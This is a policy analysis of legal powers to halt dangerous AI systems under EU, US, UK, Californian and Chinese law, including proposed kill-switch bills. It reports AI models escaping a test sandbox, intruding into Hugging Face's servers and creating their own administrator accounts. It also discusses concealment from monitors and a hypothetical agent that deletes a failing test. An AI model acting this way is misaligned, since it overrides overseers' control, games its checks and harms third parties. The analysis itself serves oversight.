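California acted more abruptly against Cruise, a driverless taxi company. On 2 October 2023, one of its cars in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. On 24 October, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, effective immediately. The department could do this because Cruise needed a permit to put the cars on the road. Developers of general-purpose models need no comparable permit in the United States, so no agency can stop them by suspending one.

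State attorneys general can ask a court for an injunction under state consumer protection laws, and in California some city attorneys can do the same. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 "nudify" websites, which use AI to turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, and asked the court to shut the sites down. The city attorney's office reported that ten such sites were offline or unavailable in California by mid-2025.

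One advantage of an injunction is that a judge examines the evidence and can tailor the order to it. But under the federal rules, an injunction binds only the defendants, their agents and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them. If a court ordered a developer to stop hosting an open-weight model, the order would not bind strangers who had already downloaded it.

### The AI Act's corrective powers

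The AI Act treats AI much as European law treats other products. It distinguishes AI systems, which are the applications people use, from the general-purpose models inside them. National market surveillance authorities, the regulators that police products on sale, supervise most systems. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office.

**Article 79**, as published by the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, covers systems that present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, but risk alone is not enough for a ban. An authority with sufficient reason to suspect a risk must first evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If the system does not comply, the authority requires the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company fails to do so, the authority must take provisional measures in its own country,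 which can include prohibiting the system.

The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have three months to object, or 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's outright prohibitions. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified, and authorities in the other member states must also take appropriate restrictive measures.

If another country objects to the measure, the **Union safeguard procedure** begins under *Article 81* (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Commission can also start it if it believes the measure breaches Union law. The Commission consults the national authority and the company, and has six months from the original notification to decide whether the measure was justified, or 60 days for a prohibited practice. If it approves the measure, all member states must restrict the system. If it rejects the measure, the country that imposed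 it must withdraw it.

**Article 82** covers high-risk systems that meet every requirement but still endanger people or the public interest. The authority can require the company to remove the risk, and the Commission reviews the measure, according to the summary in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 82*. The authority can therefore act without a violation when the prescribed checks miss a danger.

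**Article 93** is the provision written for models. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* lists three things the Commission may "request" from a provider: steps to comply with certain obligations, measures to reduce a risk, and restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model. The Commission can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider and can make commitments offered there binding. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

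As worded, Article 93 oddly sets a stricter test for risk-reducing measures than for withdrawal or recall. The Commission can request risk-reducing measures only if a formal evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk at Union level, while withdrawal or recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". A provider would probably argue that the harsher measure cannot have the easier test, and the EU's general principle of proportionality would help its case.

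A restriction on the European market also doesn't necessarily stop the model elsewhere. A provider could withdraw a hosted model from the Union and keep running it for customers in America. A system may also cause harm in Europe while its provider hosts it abroad, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq. The Act claims jurisdiction over foreign providers that serve the European market, but no authority has yet shown how it would enforce a recall against one that refused.

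### What has applied since 2 August 2026

An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed who holds these powers shortly before most of them took effect. Since 27 July 2026, the AI Office has had sole charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. National authorities generally remain responsible for products that other companies build on OpenAI's models.

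The AI Office has the full powers of a market surveillance authority over the systems in its charge, including powers under the EU's general product rules to have a product withdrawn, recalled or made inoperable. It must notify the authority of the country concerned before restricting or withdrawing a system. It can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on a company that does not take the corrective action it has ordered. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to step in, but the office has up to four months to say whether it will.

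The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models, including Article 93, have applied since 2 August 2026. The national procedures also apply, but national authorities have fewer requirements to enforce for now. The amending law postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, until 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, until 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before those dates will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

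Article 79 requires a breach of the Act, so an authority can currently use it mainly against prohibited practices and transparency failures. A recital in Springlex's copy of the Act lists those two categories and high-risk systems as the procedure's targets. Article 82 covers only high-risk systems and will have little use before December 2027.

Even then, the procedures may be too slow for an incident like the one at Hugging Face. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures after a provider reports a serious incident with a high-risk system, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*. OpenAI's models spent three days inside Hugging Face's systems. A seven-day limit could help prevent a second attack, but only if the provider knew about the first one and reported it.

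### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The summer's intrusions have been the Commission's first serious test. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, announced that the AI Office had sent providers of the most advanced models requests for information on security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Virkkunen did not name the companies, but Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. Both had already voluntarily supplied documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient.

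On 24 November the Commission received replies from OpenAI and Anthropic to its requests for information, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings as early as that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. This was still the position on 6 December, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). The Commission has not asked either company to withdraw a model.

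The main legal dispute is whether the Act covers both companies' incidents, which happened during tests. Some lawyers doubt that it does, because the Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. The Commission would probably point to Article 55, which requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks from developing those models. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

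That argument is easier to make about a company's safety practices than about a particular prototype. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell powerful models in Europe, so the Commission can plausibly ask how the companies test them. But the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was never on the market, so even if the Commission won the argument and fined OpenAI, it could hardly use Article 93 to withdraw or recall that model. It would have to rely on the other parts of the article, which concern compliance and reducing risk.

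### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Data protection authorities showed well before the AI Act took effect that they could take a chatbot offline. Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, lets them temporarily or permanently restrict or ban the processing of personal data. A chatbot has to process what its users type, and usually their account data too, so such an order can in effect suspend the service.

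Italy's authority, the Garante, used this power against **ChatGPT** on 30 March 2023. The order, which its president signed alone under an urgent procedure, temporarily prohibited OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante said that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no adequate legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. It also objected that ChatGPT's answers about people were sometimes wrong. OpenAI blocked access from Italy the next day.

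On 11 April the Garante listed the conditions OpenAI had to meet to get the order lifted, most of them due by 30 April. They included a clearer privacy notice and ways for people to object to the use of their data for training. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after making changes, including an age check for Italian users. The investigation continued and led to a €15 million fine in December 2024, which OpenAI contested.

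The block lasted four weeks and affected only Italy. OpenAI kept running the model elsewhere and did not have to retrain it without Italians' data before restoring service. The order worked quickly because OpenAI controlled access and wanted to return to Italy.

**DeepSeek**, a Chinese developer, was less cooperative. On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked it what personal data it collected, where it stored them and whether it used them for training. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante called the reply wholly insufficient, opened an investigation and, again under Article 58(2)(f), prohibited the company from processing Italian users' data with immediate effect.

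The DeepSeek app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but people who had installed it could still open it, and the website remained reachable for at least some users. The order set no end date, and unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek did not negotiate a return within weeks. DeepSeek had released the weights of its R1 model ten days before the order, so anyone in Italy could run a copy on their own machine without sending the company any data. The order did not cover such copies.

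The Garante could act alone in both cases because neither company then had an EU establishment that would have put another country's regulator in the lead. OpenAI has since made its Irish subsidiary responsible for European users' data, so Ireland's regulator now normally takes the lead. The Garante could still use the GDPR's urgency procedure to adopt provisional measures in Italy, but for no more than three months.

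The GDPR also limits such orders to problems with personal data. An authority can act because a chatbot mishandles that data, but not merely because a model can help someone break into a bank, however serious the danger.

### Britain and China

Britain has no dedicated power to order an AI system to stop. According to the Mondaq article, the Export Control Act 2002 applies to software and technology with both civilian and military uses, which could include some AI models. But the Act would not directly prevent a British company from using British technology at home. One MP has proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to fill the gap.

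In an extreme case, ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It lets them make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or, through war or terrorism, national security. Disruption of communications, energy supplies or health services can qualify. The regulations can prohibit specified activities and allow the government to requisition or destroy property. Ministers must show that existing law is insufficient or too slow, and the regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. The government did not use this power even during the Covid-19 pandemic, so its application to AI has to be inferred from the text of the statute.

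China has a more direct power over AI services offered to the public. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 21 applies where other laws prescribe no penalty. It lets regulators warn a provider that breaks the rules and order it to correct the problem, or order it to suspend the service if it refuses or the case is serious. Article 20 lets the national internet regulator have other bodies take technical measures against a service from abroad that breaks Chinese rules.

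Chinese regulators remove AI products in large numbers. In June 2025 the internet regulator said it had dealt with more than 3,500 apps, agents and other AI products in the first phase of a campaign against misuse. But the Interim Measures cover services offered to the public in China and exclude research and development that does not serve the public. An accident with a model still under development would fall outside them, as it may fall outside the AI Act.

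## Who would give the order under the laws now proposed

Legislators in Washington, London and Sacramento have proposed laws for stopping dangerous AI systems, but they disagree about who should decide. Some proposals would give the decision to a minister, one would leave it to the company, and California's latest plan names no particular official. In every case, the company or a data centre would carry out the decision. The main American bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let officials give instructions, but Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that it gives them no direct access to a developer's servers.

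| Proposal | Who decides | Who must comply | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US House, 2026) | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting two other officials | Large commercial developers and operators | Take any proportionate step, up to full shutdown |
| AI Emergency Button Act (US Senate, 2026) | The company | Sellers of advanced models in the United States | Build a switch, and choose when to use it |
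| Sobel and Clement-Jones amendments (UK, 2026) | Ministers | Data centre operators in the UK | Shut down an AI system or a whole data centre |
| California expert panel (2026) | "State officials" | Companies that refuse to contain a dangerous system | Shut the system down at once |
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | The company, or a court if the Attorney General sued | Developers of the largest models and operators of large computing clusters | Be able to stop a model completely, including its training |

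### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Lieu argues that procedures should be set before an emergency, and he presents the bill as a remedy for the June order against Anthropic, in which officials improvised with export law and had no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

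The bill gives the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA is the part of the department that helps defend civilian government networks, power grids and hospitals against attack. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but does not need their agreement.

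CISA is a reasonable choice to judge how an attack might spread, but less obviously qualified to judge a model. The government's specialists in testing advanced models work at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The bill does not mention the centre, so the centre's advice would probably have to come through the Commerce Secretary.

**A company must comply** only if it operates the AI system and offers it to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar. The system must also have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at current American cloud prices, and have earned the company and its affiliates at least $500 million in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

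Both thresholds could miss important models. As cloud computing gets cheaper, developers can train larger models for less than $100 million. The revenue test is based on the past year's revenue, so it may not cover a model that has just launched, as Fable 5 had when the Commerce Department acted. Homeland Security could fix some of these problems, because the bill requires it to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

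A model that its developer uses only in-house appears to fall outside the bill. The bill covers a company only if it makes "such technology" available to a third party, and OpenAI never offered customers the prototype mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion. Homeland Security could argue that OpenAI qualifies because it sells other expensive models, and that the emergency power then extends to everything it runs. The definition of covered technology gives this argument some support, since it does not require a release. But all three conditions for a covered company refer to the same technology, and a company fighting an order would insist on that reading.

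The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so Homeland Security might have had no power to act in July even if the prototype had been on sale. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes both limits, and Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* also describes the testing exclusion.

This gap is odd in a bill that the press treated as a response to the Hugging Face intrusion. It probably exists because the bill was drafted first. The sponsor's copy of the U.S. House of Representatives bill is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion. The date also weakens the complaint in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident.

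The bill also would not cover a business that licenses closed weights and runs them only for its own purposes, like the hypothetical cyber firm in the Brown University paper. It would not give Homeland Security power over the owner of the building where a model runs, unless that owner also qualifies as a covered company.

The Secretary could order more than companies would have to prepare for. Within 90 days of enactment, Homeland Security would have to issue rules requiring companies to be able to stop inference, end user access, suspend risky accounts and shut the technology down. It would also have to consider requiring the gentler steps on the bill's graded list, but could decide not to.

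In an emergency the Secretary could order any action proportionate to the incident, including throttling. A company without throttling controls might have to shut the system down instead. The department must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, but the bill does not repeat this duty for emergency orders.

A company that receives an order must preserve the weights and the telemetry (the automatic record of what the system did), warn users and operators where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. Homeland Security must then verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review, and report the order to Congress. The company can ask for reconsideration and go to the federal appeals court in Washington, but asking for reconsideration does not pause the order.

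**Penalties** reach $2 million a day for breaking the bill's general requirements and $20 million a day for violating its emergency provisions. Both require notice and an opportunity for a hearing first. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, $20 million is about 15 times what it earns from the model in a day. But a company earning more than $7.3 billion a year from a model would lose more revenue by switching it off than it would pay in fines. The penalty is therefore weakest against the companies with the most widely used models. The AI Act's daily penalties avoid this problem because they rise with a company's income.

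Under the bill, the Secretary can refer a case to the Attorney General, who can ask a federal court for an injunction. A judge can hold a company in contempt if it ignores the injunction. The bill also excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovery. Read literally, this would protect a company whose shutdown mechanism failed in an emergency because of a software bug, if it fixed the bug within that time.

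The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress in January. Otherwise the bill will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu would then have more influence, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest leadership post.

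### Kennedy's bill and Paul's objection

The AI Emergency Button Act, proposed by Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch. Anews reported that the company, not the federal government, would be responsible for using it.

On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He warned that an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for drug prescription analysis. The next day, according to WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), Paul said Congress should hear from people in the industry before regulating it. He had offered to set up a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent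 AI, but Kennedy refused because another study could cause delay.

Paul's concern about scope is reasonable, and the thresholds in Lieu's bill address only part of it. A small developer's prescription tool would not meet them, but if the tool ran on a large model that the government shut down, the doctor would still lose the tool.

Kennedy's approach appeals mainly because it gives officials no new power to misuse. It also leaves the decision with the people who know the system best. That knowledge did not help much at OpenAI in June, when on-call staff advised against stopping the ExploitGym run. A rule requiring companies to have a shutdown switch would not have changed their advice.

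Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Reason that under Lieu's bill companies might settle for meeting the government's standard and stop competing to be safer, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". The same objection applies to Kennedy's bill. This is a real risk if the standard is a checklist. The objection is less convincing against a duty to show that a shutdown works, because few companies currently have to prove that to anyone outside the company.

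Kennedy said after the vote attempt that Republican senators did not want to regulate AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found that no vote was scheduled on Kennedy's measure, Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence or a bipartisan safety bill from Josh Hawley. Paul's objection ended the fast-track attempt, so Kennedy needs a committee's support or floor time under the Senate's ordinary process.

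### The British amendments

British legislators have concentrated on data centres. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, worked with the campaign group ControlAI on an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security duties for essential services and their suppliers. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes a last-resort power for the Secretary of State, a senior cabinet minister, to order the shutdown of UK data centres during an AI emergency.

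The minister could also order the shutdown of a particular AI system, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Data centre operators would have to install the equipment needed to comply and hold regular emergency exercises. After an incident, they could not resume operations until they had reduced the risk and introduced monitoring. The government would give as much notice as possible, and operators could challenge the decision in the High Court. Eleven MPs, including former Conservative ministers, supported the plan, but the government did not endorse it.

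In September Lord Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar emergency powers in the House of Lords. He called them a "democratically accountable" way to halt a runaway system and said ministers should use them only as a last resort, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

Unlike an order to a developer, an order to a data centre can work when the developer is unknown or refuses to cooperate. But it is also likely to be less precise, especially if the operator does not know which of its customers' machines are running the model.

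It cannot stop a model running abroad, which matters in Britain because most of the leading models come from American companies. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the Lords amendment but said it "only solves half the problem", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Boost worries more about foreign control of services that Britain depends on. The June order against Anthropic supports that concern, since a decision in Washington cut off British users too, and H.R. 9917 would allow this to happen again.

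*UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported on 4 September that UK ministers were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. On 12 October the government said it would look at strengthening the cyber bill, while the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute studied how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). An amendment followed on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says it would help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed regulations to follow.

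Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* describes a government clause from the same month as much more far-reaching. If an energy company or data centre used an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier wherever it was based. The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems, require it to run its own tests and impose sanctions if it refused.

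In that account, the clause gives ministers no explicit power to order a shutdown, but it does give them a way to pressure foreign developers, which neither kill-switch amendment does. Smith, who opposes the clause, argues that it could make companies slower to release models in Britain. The article cites Centre for the Governance of AI research which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. Smith expected the following Monday, 26 October, to be Parliament's only real chance to examine the clause.

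### California, from SB 1047 to the 2026 report

California's legislature passed a shutdown bill, SB 1047, two years before the Hugging Face intrusion. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing power. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to shut it down completely, along with any copies and modified versions the developer controlled. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed the ability to cut off customers who were training or running these models.

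The duty applied before training began, so SB 1047 would have covered models their developers never released. Unlike H.R. 9917, it would not have let any official order a shutdown directly. The state's Attorney General would have had to sue and ask a judge for an injunction. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could also have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation.

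Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to H.R. 9917, which also has a $100 million computing threshold.

In November 2026 Newsom released a four-expert panel's recommendations, which would give the state a more direct power than SB 1047 had offered. State officials could order an immediate shutdown if a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. CalMatters, which reported the plan, does not name the office that would give the order. Developers of large systems would also have to show that they can shut them down in an emergency.

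The power could work differently depending on which office holds it. Under SB 53, California's 2025 AI safety law, developers report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, while the Attorney General enforces the law in court. The emergency office would get the first warning but has little experience evaluating AI models. The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI the same week the report came out, seeking to hold it responsible for its agents' cyberattacks. An official who is suing a company would find it harder to persuade it that an emergency order was impartial.

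Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law", and legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Congress could still restrict parts of the plan. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would stop states from adding new obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. Those obligations include the reports and audits that officials would need to decide when to issue a shutdown order, though shutdown orders themselves are not mentioned. According to a summary that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, published on 19 November, states could keep laws that are more protective than the federal rules.

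### Choosing between a minister, an agency, a court and the company

A company can act faster than any official once it understands the problem, because it already has the logs and access to the machines. But it also has the strongest reason to delay, because it could lose customers to rivals that carry on. This may be one reason some executives have asked for outside limits. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed, according to Stanciuc. An order binding every developer would remove the disadvantage of stopping first, but H.R. 9917 would let the Secretary act only against the company responsible for an incident.

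Outside auditors could provide a second opinion, but they can also have conflicts of interest. Rif Saurous, who works at the auditing nonprofit METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that those companies keep working with them. The California panel proposed licensing auditors and suggested that the state consider assigning evaluations to them, so that developers no longer choose who examines their models.

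Ministers can also act quickly, as the June order showed, but only if they know what is happening. Until OpenAI connected its models to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, a minister with the power to order a shutdown within an hour would have had nothing to act on. Thierer thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use H.R. 9917 immediately against a cyber intrusion, and the July timeline supports this.

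The reporting deadline may therefore matter more than the rank of the person who signs the order. H.R. 9917 gives companies 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. The California panel would cut the state's current 15-day deadline to 48 hours. A 48-hour deadline would not have helped while OpenAI misunderstood its own evidence, but it would have brought officials in much sooner after 20 July than H.R. 9917 requires.

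A court is better protected from political pressure than a minister and has no commercial interest in the outcome. It can also act quickly, since a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order on the day someone asks for one. But somebody has to bring the case and show a probable breach of the law. Bonta, for example, sued about four months after the Hugging Face intrusion. Judges also depend on experts from the two sides to explain the technology, and in an emergency the government may be the only side with time to prepare. Courts are therefore more useful for reviewing an order than for issuing the first one.

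Specialist agencies are the strongest candidates to give the order if expertise is the test. Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would put the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories, in charge of testing the most advanced models. Refusing to take part would cost at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill has been in the Senate Commerce Committee since September 2025.

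In Britain, Lord Lionel Tarassenko has proposed amendments on statutory powers for the AI Security Institute, which now tests models by agreement with their developers. Lord Birt wants a single Office for Cyber Resilience, but the government rejects having one regulator, according to Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK*. The same article reports that the government has abolished the science and technology department, which originally proposed the cyber bill, and that the department for culture and media has taken the bill over. This is a reason to create a lasting institution, though the article doesn't present it as one.

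An agency can also act quickly. Italy's data protection authority, which is independent of ministers, acted against DeepSeek within two days. But it was enforcing a law it already knew well, and it did not have to decide whether a model was out of control.

The main argument for giving a minister this power is accountability. Shutting down a widely used model could interrupt hospitals, banks and public services. Legislators can question a minister about that decision and remove a government that makes it badly, while an independent regulator is harder to hold responsible. But ministers have their own interests, because governments buy AI systems, promote their countries' AI companies and sometimes face those companies in court. The Pentagon was already in a court fight with Anthropic when Commerce imposed its June order.

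A law could combine these strengths by having a specialist agency make the technical finding and a minister decide whether the danger justifies the disruption. H.R. 9917 comes close, since the Secretary must act through CISA's director when determining that an incident has occurred. But the separation is weak, because the director works for the Secretary and the bill does not require the agency to publish its finding or allow it to refuse to make one.

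## When a system may be declared dangerous or unlawful

Officials usually cannot use a shutdown power until they make a designation, however worrying a system looks. A designation is an official finding that a system or company belongs to a class subject to legal restrictions. For example, a US official might find that a model has escaped its operator's control, or a European regulator might find that an employer is using software the AI Act forbids at work.

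A system may be declared dangerous or unlawful because of what it is, what it has done or what it is likely to do. Each ground requires different evidence and is prone to different errors.

### What a system is

A law can restrict a kind of system before any example of it has hurt anyone. Article 5 of the AI Act has done this since February 2025 by prohibiting practices such as using profiling alone to predict that someone will commit a crime, building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet, and inferring the emotions of employees or students, except for medical or safety reasons. A few of the prohibitions also depend on harm, such as the ban on manipulative techniques, which applies only where they cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

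Article 5 of the EU AI Act mostly forbids selling a system, putting it into service or using it for a listed practice, so "unlawful system" is shorthand for a system with a forbidden use. A program that reads emotions from faces is illegal in a classroom, but a shop may use the same program to study its customers' reactions, subject to the Act's other rules. An order based on Article 5 should usually name the forbidden use, because the same software may be lawful for another purpose.

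Regulators can get the evidence fairly easily by reading the product's documentation and sales contracts and looking at how the customer uses it. Mistakes come mainly from the category itself, which can include harmless systems and leave out dangerous ones. Article 5, for example, does not ban a model merely because it can break into computers.

Legislators sometimes use the size of a model as a stand-in for its capability. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and its provider then has extra duties. The provider can argue that its model is an exception. Officials can check whether a model exceeds the threshold, but the threshold can miss smaller models that are dangerous, which is the weakness Newsom saw in SB 1047. The California Legislature accepted in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025)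 that smaller companies' models might one day pose significant catastrophic risk too.

Defining a forbidden capability directly is harder. Alex Sobel, who proposed the British data centre amendment, has also introduced a bill to prevent the development of "artificial superintelligence systems". Officials enforcing the bill would have to recognise superintelligence before anyone had finished building it. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that private members' bills like this one very rarely become law. The data centre amendment mentions superintelligence only in a list of subjects for ministers' six-monthly reports, so calling a system superintelligent would not trigger any power. ControlAI, which worked on both proposals, says the amendment could put the first definition of superintelligence into law.

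In March 2026 the House of Lords voted 203 to 148 to make it an offence to supply a chatbot that promotes terrorism or gives advice on it (de Wolfe, *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots*). Baroness Kidron, who proposed the offence, cited tests in which eight out of ten chatbots would help plan attacks. If those results are typical, the offence would have covered most of the market unless companies improved their safeguards. Lord Hanson, the minister, preferred a broad power to make regulations later, because "no stable technological line" separates one category of chatbot from another. Kidron replied that the government's version was "limitless in wording but uncertain in application".

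### What a system has done

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, relies on past events. The Secretary of Homeland Security can issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The U.S. House of Representatives bill defines this as any of four events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults):

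- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the technology down;
- conduct by the technology that a developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the technology of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario".

A loss-of-control scenario is one in which the technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill gives four examples: disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes context, changing operating rules or safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

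Only the deaths-or-damage test requires harm to have occurred. The loss-of-control test is especially broad, because it sets no minimum level of danger and its examples do not limit it. Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair a faulty program, and the agent deletes the software test that exposed the fault. The agent has arguably pursued a goal nobody intended, so the Secretary could issue an order. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, so it should be very mild.

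Past conduct leaves the best evidence, since investigators can examine server logs, network records and damage. They still have to work out whether the model, its user or the surrounding software was responsible. If a criminal directs a model to attack a hospital and ten patients die, the developer did not intend the attack, but the criminal may count as an "operator" who did, because the bill does not define the word. Concealment is even harder to prove, because investigators can see what a model did but can only infer an "intention".

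An official who has to wait for an incident may act too late. The incident may also be weak evidence of the present danger if the company has since repaired the fault.

### Whether the Hugging Face break-in would count

Anadolu Agency doubts that the July intrusion, which began in an evaluation, would have triggered the bill. That interpretation is reasonable, but the bill's text could be read differently.

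Under the bill, red-teaming must take place in a controlled environment, simulate real-world conditions and use adversarial methods to find faults. The Secretary could argue that the environment was no longer controlled once OpenAI's models left their sandbox, and that Hugging Face had never agreed to take part in a test.

OpenAI could reasonably answer that the bill also excludes "other structured testing". Since the bill defines red-teaming as structured testing that meets three conditions, "other" presumably covers testing that fails at least one of them, which could include a test in a poorly controlled environment. The Secretary could reply that Congress would be unlikely to intend an exclusion for safety testing to protect a break-in at another company. The exclusion therefore probably covers the escape from the sandbox, but it is much more doubtful that it covers the three days on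 Hugging Face's servers.

Even without the exclusion, the Secretary would need to show that the intrusion was one of the four events. Only loss of control remains possible, because nobody died, OpenAI has not attributed the failure of its monitoring to concealment, and no known estimate puts the damage near $100 million. OpenAI could say that its models pursued the goal it had set, a high score on the test, by means it had not intended. The Secretary could point to the administrator accounts that the models created for themselves, which look like an unauthorised change to safety restrictions.

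The exclusion matters beyond this case, because the intrusions that Anthropic and Meta disclosed also happened during testing. It also leaves out evaluations, where a developer is most likely to catch a model hiding a capability because they are designed to measure capabilities. Some exclusion is still justified, because companies would have less reason to run demanding tests if every alarming result could trigger a shutdown. Congress could apply the exclusion only while a test's effects stay on systems whose owners have agreed to the testing.

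### What a system is likely to do

Under a power proposed in California, state officials could halt a model immediately on evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. UA.News describes the evidence required as "compelling", but it is summarising another news agency's account, and the state's own wording may differ. The governor's announcement, as carried in Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), refers only to an emergency.

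The power is meant for companies that refuse to contain a system, but Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* describes a wider condition, under which officials could also act if a company is unable to contain the system. Legislators should choose the wider version, because a company that has lost control of a model may be doing all it can to stop the model.

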